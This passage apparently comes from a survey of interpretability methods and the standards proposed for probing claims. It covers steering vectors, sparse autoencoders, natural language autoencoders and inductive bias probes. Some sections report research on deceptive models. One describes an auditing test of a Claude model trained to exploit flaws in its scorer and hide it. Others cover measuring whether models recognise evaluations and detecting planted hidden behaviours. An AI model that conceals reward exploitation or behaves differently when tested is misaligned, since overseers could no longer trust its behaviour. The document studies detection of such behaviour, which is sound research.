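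One candidate, suggested by the dispute over dormant pathways, is whether real inputs ever move the activations that far along the direction. A model's responses may be roughly linear over ordinary variation but strange for vectors that never occur in normal use. The experiments would then show less about normal processing, but the strange responses would still matter to someone who steers a model by adding vectors, since steering often goes beyond ordinary variation too.

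The experiments imply that testing a steering vector at one strength doesn't predict its effect at another, and that testing two vectors separately doesn't predict their combined effect. Successful steering is also weak evidence that a vector represents the concept. In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla split steering vectors for 950 concepts into sparse-autoencoder features and looked for the feature matching each concept among the top 20. Across four steering methods and five layers of a small Gemma model, the success rate never exceeded 0.4 percent, which is no better than chance. The vectors may not represent the concepts, or the autoencoder's features may be a poor standard, which is close to Hewitt's view of them.

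The consequences for linear probes are smaller because Hewitt's experiments concern how a model responds to added vectors, while a probe reads the activations that real inputs produce. He agrees that linear probes work well and that some directions may really be linear. A probe that accurately detects negative sentiment in new text remains accurate whatever happens when someone adds a multiple of its weights to the activations. But we can't assume that its score measures how strongly the model treats the text as negative, or that doubling the score doubles the effect on what the model writes.

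## Other ways to find out what a network has learned

A probe can only find a property that someone has chosen and labelled in advance. Better controls don't remove this limit, because control tasks, random networks and interventions all test claims about a property the researcher has already chosen. When linear probes for black and white discs did badly on Othello-GPT, researchers couldn't tell from the scores that they should try "mine" and "yours" instead. An encoding probe, which predicts activations from a list of known features, can show that the list leaves a lot unexplained, but not which features are missing.

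Three other methods either need no labels or look at something other than activations. Sparse autoencoders split activations into many features, and natural language autoencoders describe activations in words. Inductive bias probes test how the network generalises after training on small new tasks.

| Method | What it needs | What it can find | How researchers check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Labelled examples of one property | That property, or something correlated with it | Accuracy on new examples, compared with a baseline |
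| Sparse autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations | Thousands of features, which someone then has to interpret | How well the features rebuild the activation, and which texts activate each one |
| Natural language autoencoder | Many unlabelled activations and two extra copies of the model | Anything the description happens to mention | How well the text rebuilds the activation, and whether its statements are true |
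| Inductive bias probe | A hypothesis about the state behind the data, and the ability to retrain the network | Whether the network generalises according to that state | Comparison with untrained networks or with a model given the true state |

### Sparse autoencoders

To rebuild an activation, a sparse autoencoder computes a strength fᵢ for each of m features, usually far more features than the activation has numbers, and then adds up their directions:

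fᵢ = max(0, eᵢ·h + bᵢ)  
ĥ = c + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here eᵢ is the vector that detects feature i, dᵢ is the direction it adds, and bᵢ and c are constants. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible while keeping most strengths at zero. The result is the weighted sum of directions described by the linear representation hypothesis, with the directions learned from the data. Training needs no labels, but someone has to work out afterwards what each feature stands for, usually by reading the texts that activate it most.

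If these features match the concepts a network represents, they should make good inputs for a probe, especially when labelled data are scarce or unreliable. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline had appeared on the front page. For each task, they trained a logistic probe on the 16 or 128 features whose average strength differed most between the two classes. They compared these probes with five ordinary methods that used the raw activations of the language model Gemma-2-9B. They used validation scores, not test scores, to choose the best method for each task, once with the autoencoder probes among the candidates and once without.

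With plenty of balanced data, this procedure chose an autoencoder probe on 14 of the 113 tasks, and average test performance fell slightly. Adding the autoencoder probes also didn't help when there were as few as two training examples or when the classes were very unequal. When the team flipped some of the training labels, or changed the test data by translating it or altering names, ordinary logistic regression did better on average than the autoencoder probes.

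In one of the failures on translated data, a single feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 on English sentences but only 0.64 on French ones, because it didn't respond to the French phrase at all. A feature can be narrower than the concept its description suggests, so learning features without labels doesn't protect a probe from distribution shift.

Kantamneni's team suspects that the small advantage earlier work reported for autoencoder probes came from weak baselines. When the team ran autoencoder probes on every token in the prompt instead of only the last, the share of datasets on which these probes beat ordinary ones rose from 2.2 to 19.6 percent. That share fell to 8.7 percent when the ordinary probes also used every token.

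Autoencoders look more useful for finding things nobody thought to label. When Kantamneni and colleagues used one to distinguish human text from ChatGPT's, they found a feature that scored 0.82 but responded mostly to punctuation. In that dataset, ChatGPT's texts more often ended in a period and human texts in a space, so a probe could do well without detecting anything about the writing. But they also found this problem with an ordinary probe, by running it over 2.8 million tokens of other text and looking at what activated it most. An autoencoder can still separate clues that a probe combines into one score.

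The descriptions of features can also be wrong. One feature identified places in Italy with an AUROC of 0.989, but a language model described it as responding to the names of researchers and scientific authors. An autoencoder also loses part of the activation. The one in *Decodability is Not Causality* had a normalised error of 0.21, where 0 would be a perfect reconstruction.

Results from 2026 haven't clearly changed this picture. In the informal essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata questions whether researchers need a second network at all, arguing that a network's own neurons are mostly understandable and that design flaws in one old image classifier made them look hopelessly tangled. With ordinary improvements to that design, at least 99 percent of the neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret, compared with almost none in the original. Cammarata presents the argument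 as a working hypothesis. If it holds for language models, researchers could avoid the reconstruction error, but they would still have to interpret each neuron correctly.

A well-described feature also may not matter to the output. Features that closely matched a truth probe often had little effect on the model's answers when researchers removed them. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) includes a preliminary report that a feature's connections to later parts of the network predict whether it will steer the model. That could help researchers choose which features to test, but they would still need to run the intervention.

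### Describing activations in words

A natural language autoencoder describes activations in ordinary text instead of with a fixed list of features. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) builds one from two copies of the language model under study. One copy, the verbalizer, writes a description of an activation. The other, the reconstructor, is trained to rebuild the activation from that description alone.

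Both copies first learn from summaries that another model wrote of short pieces of text. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that help the reconstructor, while the reconstructor learns to use them better. The measure of success is

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

where ĥ is the rebuilt activation and h̄ is the average activation. This is R² applied to whole activations. It was typically 0.3 to 0.4 after the summaries and reached 0.6 to 0.8 by the end of training.

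This method can reveal properties that nobody would have thought to probe for. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The descriptions of its activations mentioned Russian even before the word "vodka" appeared in the prompt. This led the researchers to suspect a fault in the training data, where they found English prompts paired with responses still in another language. A probe could have tested whether the model represented the user as a Russian speaker, but only if someone had thought to look for this.

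Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee that a description is true, or even readable. In some early runs without the summaries, the descriptions turned into gibberish while reconstruction improved. In the final versions, paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made reconstruction only slightly worse, so the verbalizer wasn't relying much on a hidden code. But false statements can still help reconstruction. If a text is about Korean history, the reconstructor can infer the rough topic even from a description that names the wrong king. Consistent with this, deleting false statements related to the text hurt reconstruction more than deleting unrelated false ones, though deleting true statements hurt it most.

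The descriptions contained many false statements about the text, at about the same rate throughout training. Statements about general themes were more reliable than specific details, as were statements that recurred across neighboring tokens. Readers can check statements about the text by reading it, but they can't check claims about what the model suspects or plans that way.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also ran five tests in which they knew what information the descriptions should contain. Scores rose during training for all three Claude models they studied, but some gains were small, such as Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 83 to 86 percent on a classification test. The tests show that training improves the descriptions, but they don't show that the descriptions work better than a probe, because a language model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five.

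Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares its new tool with others in an auditing test. An AI auditor examined a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to exploit known flaws in the system that scores its answers, and to hide that it was doing so. With the new tool and no access to the training data, the auditor identified this motive in 12 to 15 percent of runs. Without the new tool, it succeeded in under 3 percent, even with other interpretability tools. Sparse autoencoders revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the motive that connected them. The new tool's success also depended on the layer, since descriptions from a later layer mentioned the habits but not the motive.

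Like a powerful probe, the verbalizer may work out things that the original network did not, and the worry is greater here because the verbalizer is a whole language model. For example, its descriptions indicated that Claude recognised an evaluation on 26 percent of problems from a popular coding benchmark, compared with less than 1 percent of real conversations. But the verbalizer might have recognised the benchmark's style when Claude did not. Fraser-Taliente's team argues that it has limited room to do this because it sees one activation and not the whole text. They also found that the descriptions mentioned evaluation more often when they steered the model toward believing it was in a test, and tended to mention it less often when they made the prompts more realistic. This supports using the measure to compare conditions, but it doesn't rule out inference by the verbalizer, since both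 changes also affect the activations it reads.

To test whether the model uses what a description mentions, a researcher can edit the description. Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it", and the description suggested that it planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The team changed the rabbit references to mouse ones, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference to the model's activation:

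h′ = h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖, where Δ = ĥ_edited − ĥ_original

The number α sets the strength. The model changed its rhyme as intended only about half the time, and some of the results were strange. A mouse-related vector might also make the word "mouse" more likely, whatever the model had planned. Another experiment avoids this objection. The model was asked for an odd number but also saw a formula that rewarded even ones, and it usually gave an even number. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made it give odd numbers more often, although the edit didn't add the word "odd". These results are evidence that the model uses the information in these two descriptions, but any other description would need its own test.

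Anthropic tries to confirm the descriptions from natural language autoencoders with other methods before fully trusting them. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and argues that such changes make it more urgent to improve monitors that inspect activations. Natural language autoencoders require much more computation for this than linear probes, because they write about 500 tokens for every activation they read, while a linear probe computes one weighted sum.

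### Testing how a network generalises

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, don't read activations at all. They give three reasons: a probe can't show which of several decodable properties a network uses, its score depends on how the researcher labels the state, and researchers still disagree about how complex a probe should be.

The inductive bias probe starts with a hypothesis about the state behind the data, such as the position of the discs on a board. The researcher invents many small tasks whose answers depend only on that state, trains a fresh copy of the network on each, and compares its predictions for new inputs. A network that generalises according to the board should make the same prediction for two games that reach the same position by different moves. The probe gives one score for making the same prediction when the state is the same, and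 another for making different predictions when the states differ. The second score is needed because a network that always gave the same answer would get a perfect score on the first.

In their main experiment, a transformer trained on the orbits of simulated planets predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999. Newton's laws determine these orbits from the masses, relative positions and relative velocities of the bodies. When the researchers trained the network on 100 small tasks based on those quantities, it often made similar predictions when the quantities were very different and different predictions when they were similar.

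They then trained it to predict the force of gravity and searched for a formula that matched its predictions. The correct law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses and r is the distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems, and none was right. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which ignores both the distance and the other mass. A model given the true state led to the correct law every time.

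The comparison may be somewhat unfair to the network. A light planet's path hardly depends on its own mass, but the force on it does, so the network may not have been able to infer the mass, which the other model received directly. However, the distance could be calculated from the coordinates, and three of the five formulas did not include it.

Vafa's team ran the same kind of test on Othello and on the simpler task of tracking a position that moves left and right along a line of five places. In the table, 1 is a perfect score and 0 is the score of an uninformative network.

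| Network | Line, same state | Line, different states | Othello, same board | Othello, different boards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, untrained | 0.268 | 0.742 | 0.708 | 0.843 |
| Transformer, trained | 0.483 | 0.677 | 0.703 | 0.624 |
| Recurrent (LSTM), untrained | 0.456 | 0.718 | 0.438 | 0.681 |
| Recurrent (LSTM), trained | 0.782 | 0.921 | 0.563 | 0.610 |

Training the transformer to predict Othello moves didn't make it any better at treating identical boards alike, and made it worse at telling different boards apart. The networks tended to group boards that allow the same next moves. When Vafa and colleagues trained the networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got discs wrong but still produced a board with the right legal moves. Networks that scored better on these measures also learned other tasks about the board more successfully.

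These results don't necessarily contradict the interventions on Othello-GPT, in which changing the board in the activations changed the predicted moves. Those interventions tested what the network uses to predict moves with its weights unchanged, whereas an inductive bias probe trains the network further to test what it relies on when it learns something new. Nikolaou's team proved that a transformer almost always has different activations for different inputs, even for two games that reach the same board. Further training can therefore lead the network to use the order of moves even if the activations also represent the board.

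A low score is therefore weak evidence that a network doesn't represent the state or use it for its original task. A high score would show that the network generalises as if it used the state, but not which activations are responsible. Like ordinary probes, the method can only test for a state that someone has already proposed.

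## Standards proposed for claims based on probes, and where they conflict

Since 2021, researchers have proposed several sets of standards for probing studies. Some list experiments to run, while others limit what researchers may conclude from them. Accuracy alone is not sufficient evidence under any of these standards, but they differ on which controls to use, whether every study needs an intervention, and whether a probe can help show that a model is safe.

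### A menu and a checklist

In the 2021 review, Belinkov organises the advice by goal. Every study should define its network, its probe and the data used for each, compare the probe's accuracy with a lower and an upper bound, such as the majority baseline and human accuracy, and include a control. Belinkov suggests a control task with random labels for properties of words, and a control dataset for properties of sentences. The researcher trains the network on a control dataset where the property can't help it do its task, as Ravichander's team did with sentences in the past tense.

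Other checks depend on the question, so no study has to do everything on the list. A researcher who wants to know how easy a property is to extract may need to measure the probe's complexity, and one who wants to know whether the network uses the property may need to intervene. Where possible, Belinkov prefers methods that need no training, such as inferring a sentence's structure from the network's attention weights, because they can't learn the task themselves.

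In their November 2026 survey, Barez and colleagues give six standards that they don't tie to particular goals:

- Report a control-task baseline.
- Use the least expressive probe, unless there is a good reason for a more complex one.
- Test causal relevance, for example by erasing the property or swapping activations.
- Report how accuracy changes across layers as well as its peak.
- Distinguish the presence of information from its use.
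- Check that the result holds for other random seeds and other splits of the data.

They also sort the uses of probes into two groups:

| Appropriate | Inappropriate |
|---|---|
| Showing that information is present | Claiming that the network uses it |
| Comparing how strongly different layers encode a property | Concluding from low accuracy that a property is absent |
| Checking activations for sensitive information | Claiming to understand a mechanism from probes alone |
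| Suggesting hypotheses for causal experiments | Supporting a causal hypothesis with probe results |
| Early detection, or deciding what to examine further | Evaluating alignment or safety |

Barez and colleagues think probing is most productive for generating hypotheses to test with interventions. In their list, they call for a causal test without exceptions, but in their table they accept some claims without one. The most sensible reading is that only claims that a model uses the information a probe finds need the test. Comparisons between layers also need more care than the table suggests, because ranking ELMo's layers by accuracy gave the opposite order from ranking them by selectivity.

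*Refit the Probe* (June 2026) adds a condition to the causal test. After removing a direction, the researcher should train a new probe on the altered activations before interpreting the result, because the property may still be readable along other directions. Elazar's team did this after each round of erasure. When the paper's experiments erased everything that linear probes could read about the property, the networks did turn out to depend on that property. The paper also warns against intervening only at the layer where the probe is most accurate, because in every pretrained model it covers, deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at a different layer.

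### Probe results as statistical estimates

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats any explanation of a network as an estimate from limited data. Before fitting one, the researcher should settle which questions it must answer, what form it may take, and how to measure its errors. The quality of an explanation e is then its average error,

L(e) = average over questions q of D(true answer to q, e's answer to q)

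where D measures how far apart two answers are. For an ordinary linear probe, the questions concern inputs that the network processes normally, the allowed explanations are linear functions of the activation, and D is a classification loss. None of these questions asks what would happen if someone changed the activations, so a low error can't support a claim about that.

Under this standard, researchers report the remaining error, the uncertainty, a comparison with a null such as randomly initialised networks, and the scope of the claim. If several directions predict the property equally well, researchers should report the whole set instead of picking one. They don't have to write out the formula, but they should be able to say what its parts are.

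The paper argues that this need not take much compute, since 20 random networks can be enough. It also suggests randomly rotating the activations as another null that is quick to run. But a linear probe can undo the rotation and give the same scores as before, so random weights or shuffled labels are better choices.

The framework exempts exploratory work, whose purpose is to generate hypotheses. Barez and colleagues consider generating hypotheses the best use of probes, so a researcher could follow both papers and never compare a probe with a null. This does little harm if an intervention follows, because a false lead then results in only one failed experiment. The exemption shouldn't apply if the probe's accuracy is itself the published finding.

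### When the wording of a prompt decides the result

Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, proposes standards for probes made by subtracting the average activations of two groups of prompts. Researchers have used such probes to measure evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell a test from ordinary use, and to ask whether it grows with model size. One group of prompts announces a test, and the other suggests normal use. The score for a model is

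score = highest value of |AUROC − 0.5| at any layer

so an AUROC of 0.3 counts as much as one of 0.7.

Noël wrote six test wordings and six wordings for normal use, which make 36 pairs, and used the same tasks in all of them. Across four Qwen models of different sizes, score correlated positively with model size for 21 pairs and negatively for 15. With the test wording held fixed, changing only the wording for normal use moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82. Two published studies had reported correlations of opposite sign, and Noël's range includes both results.

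The directions also depended on the wording. Two directions made from the same pair of wordings but different tasks had a cosine similarity of 0.9995, compared with 0.37 for directions from different pairs. Only 0.8 percent of the variation in the scores came from consistent differences between the models. On a scale where 1 means a perfectly reliable comparison of the models, unlimited test items would raise the reliability from 0.018 to only 0.021, while unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. These estimates rest on four models and on wordings that Noël chose, but the correlation was also sometimes positive and sometimes negative in two other model families.

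Noël therefore asks researchers who compare models to use many prompts, combine every wording of one kind with every wording of the other, and report each score. Noël also asks them to score a direction that carries no information about evaluation. In the usual test set, the "test" items are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others are real requests from users, so even such a direction separates them fairly well. An ordinary control task would not reveal this problem, because these probes never train on the test set's labels and so can't memorise them.

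### How often do claims exceed the evidence?

Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to match their wording to their evidence. The checklist covers what quantity the researchers measured, which rung of the causal ladder their method reaches and which their claim needs, what other explanations remain, how they varied the experiment, and where the result applies. Claims about interventions should also specify which changes to the activations they cover. If a claim needs a higher rung than the method reaches, researchers should run a stronger experiment or weaken the claim.

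To estimate how common such mismatches are, the team ran a pilot audit of 186 claims from 50 papers on model internals. The language model Claude Opus 4.5 extracted and rated the claims under human supervision. It counted "is decodable" as a claim about association, "mediates" as one about intervention, and "encodes" or "represents" as one about counterfactuals. By this measure, 53.5 percent of the claims could suggest more than the method had shown. Most of these were one rung too high, typically because researchers had swapped activations and then written about "the circuit". Of all the claims, 12.4 percent were two rungs too high, typically because researchers had trained a probe and then written that the network "encodes" the property.

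Seven language models then rated the same claims using identical instructions. The share they rated as overclaims ranged from 34 percent for DeepSeek V3 to 66 percent for Mistral Large, with Opus 4.5 at 42 percent this time. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.66 about the methods and 0.56 about the wording, against a target of 0.6 that the team had set in advance. All seven agreed on whether a claim went too far in only 48 percent of cases. They also treated hedged claims like unhedged ones. The audit therefore shows that ambiguous wording is common but can't give a precise rate, and Joshi and colleagues stress that it doesn't show the findings are wrong.

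Whether a probing paper overclaims can depend on how the word "encodes" is interpreted. The raters' instructions put the word on the highest rung, but the checklist in the same paper uses "X encodes Y" as an example of a claim about association. Under the checklist, a probing paper that uses the word isn't overclaiming. Barez and colleagues also allow it for information that is merely present. Authors can avoid the problem by writing "decodable" instead.

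Joshi and colleagues single out the paper on Gemini's probes as an example of careful wording. It reports how well the probes detect attacks and doesn't claim to explain how the model works.

### Rules for the whole field

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public system for checking claims after publication. It opens with two peer-reviewed papers that gave contradictory explanations of the same behavior. A third paper later found that both were partly right but had used methods whose results could not be compared. The platform would collect replications, failed experiments and criticisms too small to fill a paper, and record which evidence each claim depends on.

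They leave specific guidelines to the community and want them to be minimal and open to revision, because a study can pass a checklist and still be poor. Their example of a guideline for probing is to follow up with causal interventions. For interpretability in general, they suggest running the method on null baselines and reporting negative cases.

Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, argue that claims about a network's internals should be falsifiable, reproducible and predictive. They rate probing "maybe" on falsifiability, "yes" on reproducibility and "maybe" on prediction. They also rate sparse autoencoders, the inspection of attention weights, and concept bottleneck models, which make predictions through expert-chosen concepts. None of the four methods meets all three standards.

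The "yes" for reproducibility looks generous. By their own account, a reproducible interpretation should also hold on data unlike the training data, and the harm probes Wang's team tested failed badly on new datasets. Fazl Barez co-wrote both of these papers and the survey, so their shared preference for causal evidence doesn't amount to three independent judgements.

### One probe under each standard

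An invented example helps compare the standards. A company trains a linear probe to predict whether a chatbot's user is a minor. The probe reads one activation per conversation from layer 20 and correctly classifies 94 percent of 2,000 test conversations, half of them from minors. A classifier that only counts words correctly classifies 88 percent. The table shows the checks that some of the standards would add and the strongest claim each standard would allow if those checks succeeded.

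| Standard | What the author must add | Strongest sentence allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Belinkov | Bounds and a control, plus a measure of complexity for claims about ease | "A linear probe extracts the user's age group more accurately from layer 20 than from word counts." |
| Barez and colleagues, without an intervention | Random labels, trends across layers, several seeds and data splits | "Layer 20 encodes whether the user is a minor, and the model may use this." |
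| Joshi and colleagues | The quantity measured, remaining explanations and scope | "Age group is decodable from layer 20 on these conversations, though the probe may rely on talk about school." |
| *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* | Uncertainty, a null, and other directions that fit equally well | "On conversations like these, accuracy is 94 ± 1 percent, higher than on any of 20 random networks." |
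| Lee and colleagues | A prediction that could turn out wrong | "The probe will also recognise minors who write about gardening." |
| Noël, for comparing models by their contrasting prompts | Many pairs of prompts, every score, and a direction without relevant content | "Averaged over these prompts, model A separates minors from adults better than model B." |

The margin of one point comes from the size of the test set. The standard error is √(0.94 × 0.06 / 2,000), or about 0.5 points, and a 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors each way. The margin covers only variation from the choice of test conversations, so the author would also have to repeat the training with other seeds and data to measure how much the result varies with those.

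Conversations, like sentences, rarely recur, so the author has to assign the random labels to something that does. If the same users appear in the training and test sets, the author can give each user a random label and see whether the probe memorises users. A control dataset would require training a copy of the model only on conversations with adults.

Braun would be stricter than anyone in the table, requiring both a control with random labels and a comparison with the strongest possible classifier based on surface differences between the groups. Since a classifier using word counts already reaches 88 percent, the author could say only that the groups differ too much in wording to show what the network contributes. This standard may be too strict for age, which, like harmfulness, shows in the text itself. The author could still look for a test where the wording reveals less about age, such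 as minors and adults asking the same question about a film.

An author who claims that the model uses the user's age has to intervene on the model's activations. For example, the author could put the same question about buying wine in a minor's conversation and an adult's, then swap the two activations' coordinates along the probe's direction. If the model starts or stops mentioning the legal drinking age as predicted, Barez and colleagues would let the author write that the model uses the user's age. Joshi and colleagues would allow only the narrower claim that changing this coordinate changes the model's answers on these prompts. They wouldn't let the author call it "the model's age variable", because the same direction might also carry the user's writing style, and other parts of the model might have the same effect.

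The company may care only about finding accounts to check. If 5 percent of its users are minors and the probe is right 94 percent of the time for both minors and adults, only about 45 percent of the users it flags will be minors. The company could claim that the probe helps select accounts for an age check, but not that a flagged user is probably a minor.

### Which conflicts are real?

The table summarises the main conflicts.

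| Question | Answers | Reason for the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Weak or strong probe? | Barez and colleagues: the simplest, unless there is a reason for more. Pimentel and colleagues (2020): the strongest. Belinkov: it depends on the goal. | Different goals |
| Which control? | Barez and colleagues: a control task. Belinkov: a control task for words, a control dataset for sentences. Braun: random labels and a surface classifier. | Different alternative explanations |
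| Is an intervention compulsory? | Lan and colleagues: it should follow probing. Belinkov: only to show use. | Different goals, except for detectors |
| How to choose the regularisation? | Common practice: accuracy on held-out data. Emneby and colleagues: success of interventions. | Different goals |
| Can probe results support a safety judgement? | Barez and colleagues: detection yes, evaluation no. Google DeepMind: uses probes to detect attacks. | Partly a real disagreement |

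The conflict over probe strength disappears once an author states what question the probe is meant to answer. A privacy check needs the strongest probe, while a study of what later layers can easily read needs a limited one. Barez and colleagues list checks for sensitive information as an appropriate use, so their exception for justified complexity has to cover the strong probes those checks need.

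The three controls test different explanations, so a study could run them all and get different answers without contradiction. They differ in how much computation they need, because using a control dataset means training the network again, which few people outside the large companies can do with a current language model.

The right way to choose a probe's regularisation also depends on whether the author wants an accurate detector or a direction the network responds to. These goals conflict only if the author claims that one direction is both. The author should then report accuracy and intervention results for the same version of the probe, because combining results from different versions would be misleading.

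Researchers disagree about whether a detector needs a causal explanation. Joshi and colleagues think it does when safety is at stake, while others would test it on more kinds of data instead. Researchers could settle part of this by training many detectors, measuring how much each one's direction influences the model's output, and checking whether the detectors with more influential directions work better on unfamiliar conversations. If so, the small loss of accuracy that Shafran and Geva found when they limited probes to influential directions might be worth accepting.

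The disagreement about safety is smaller than it looks, because flagging a conversation is different from judging a model, and Barez and colleagues object only to the second. The difficult case is a probe that finds nothing. Suppose that 10 percent of models have a dangerous hidden behavior, and that a probe flags 95 percent of those models and 1 percent of the others. If the probe doesn't flag a model, the chance that it is dangerous falls from 10 percent to

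(0.1 × 0.05) / (0.1 × 0.05 + 0.9 × 0.99) ≈ 0.6 percent

If the probe flags only 30 percent of dangerous models, the chance that an unflagged model is dangerous falls only to 7.3 percent. This figure depends heavily on the share of dangerous models the probe catches, which researchers have mostly measured on behaviors they planted themselves. Until someone can estimate that share for behaviors nobody planted, the ban on judging a model safe from probe results is reasonable.
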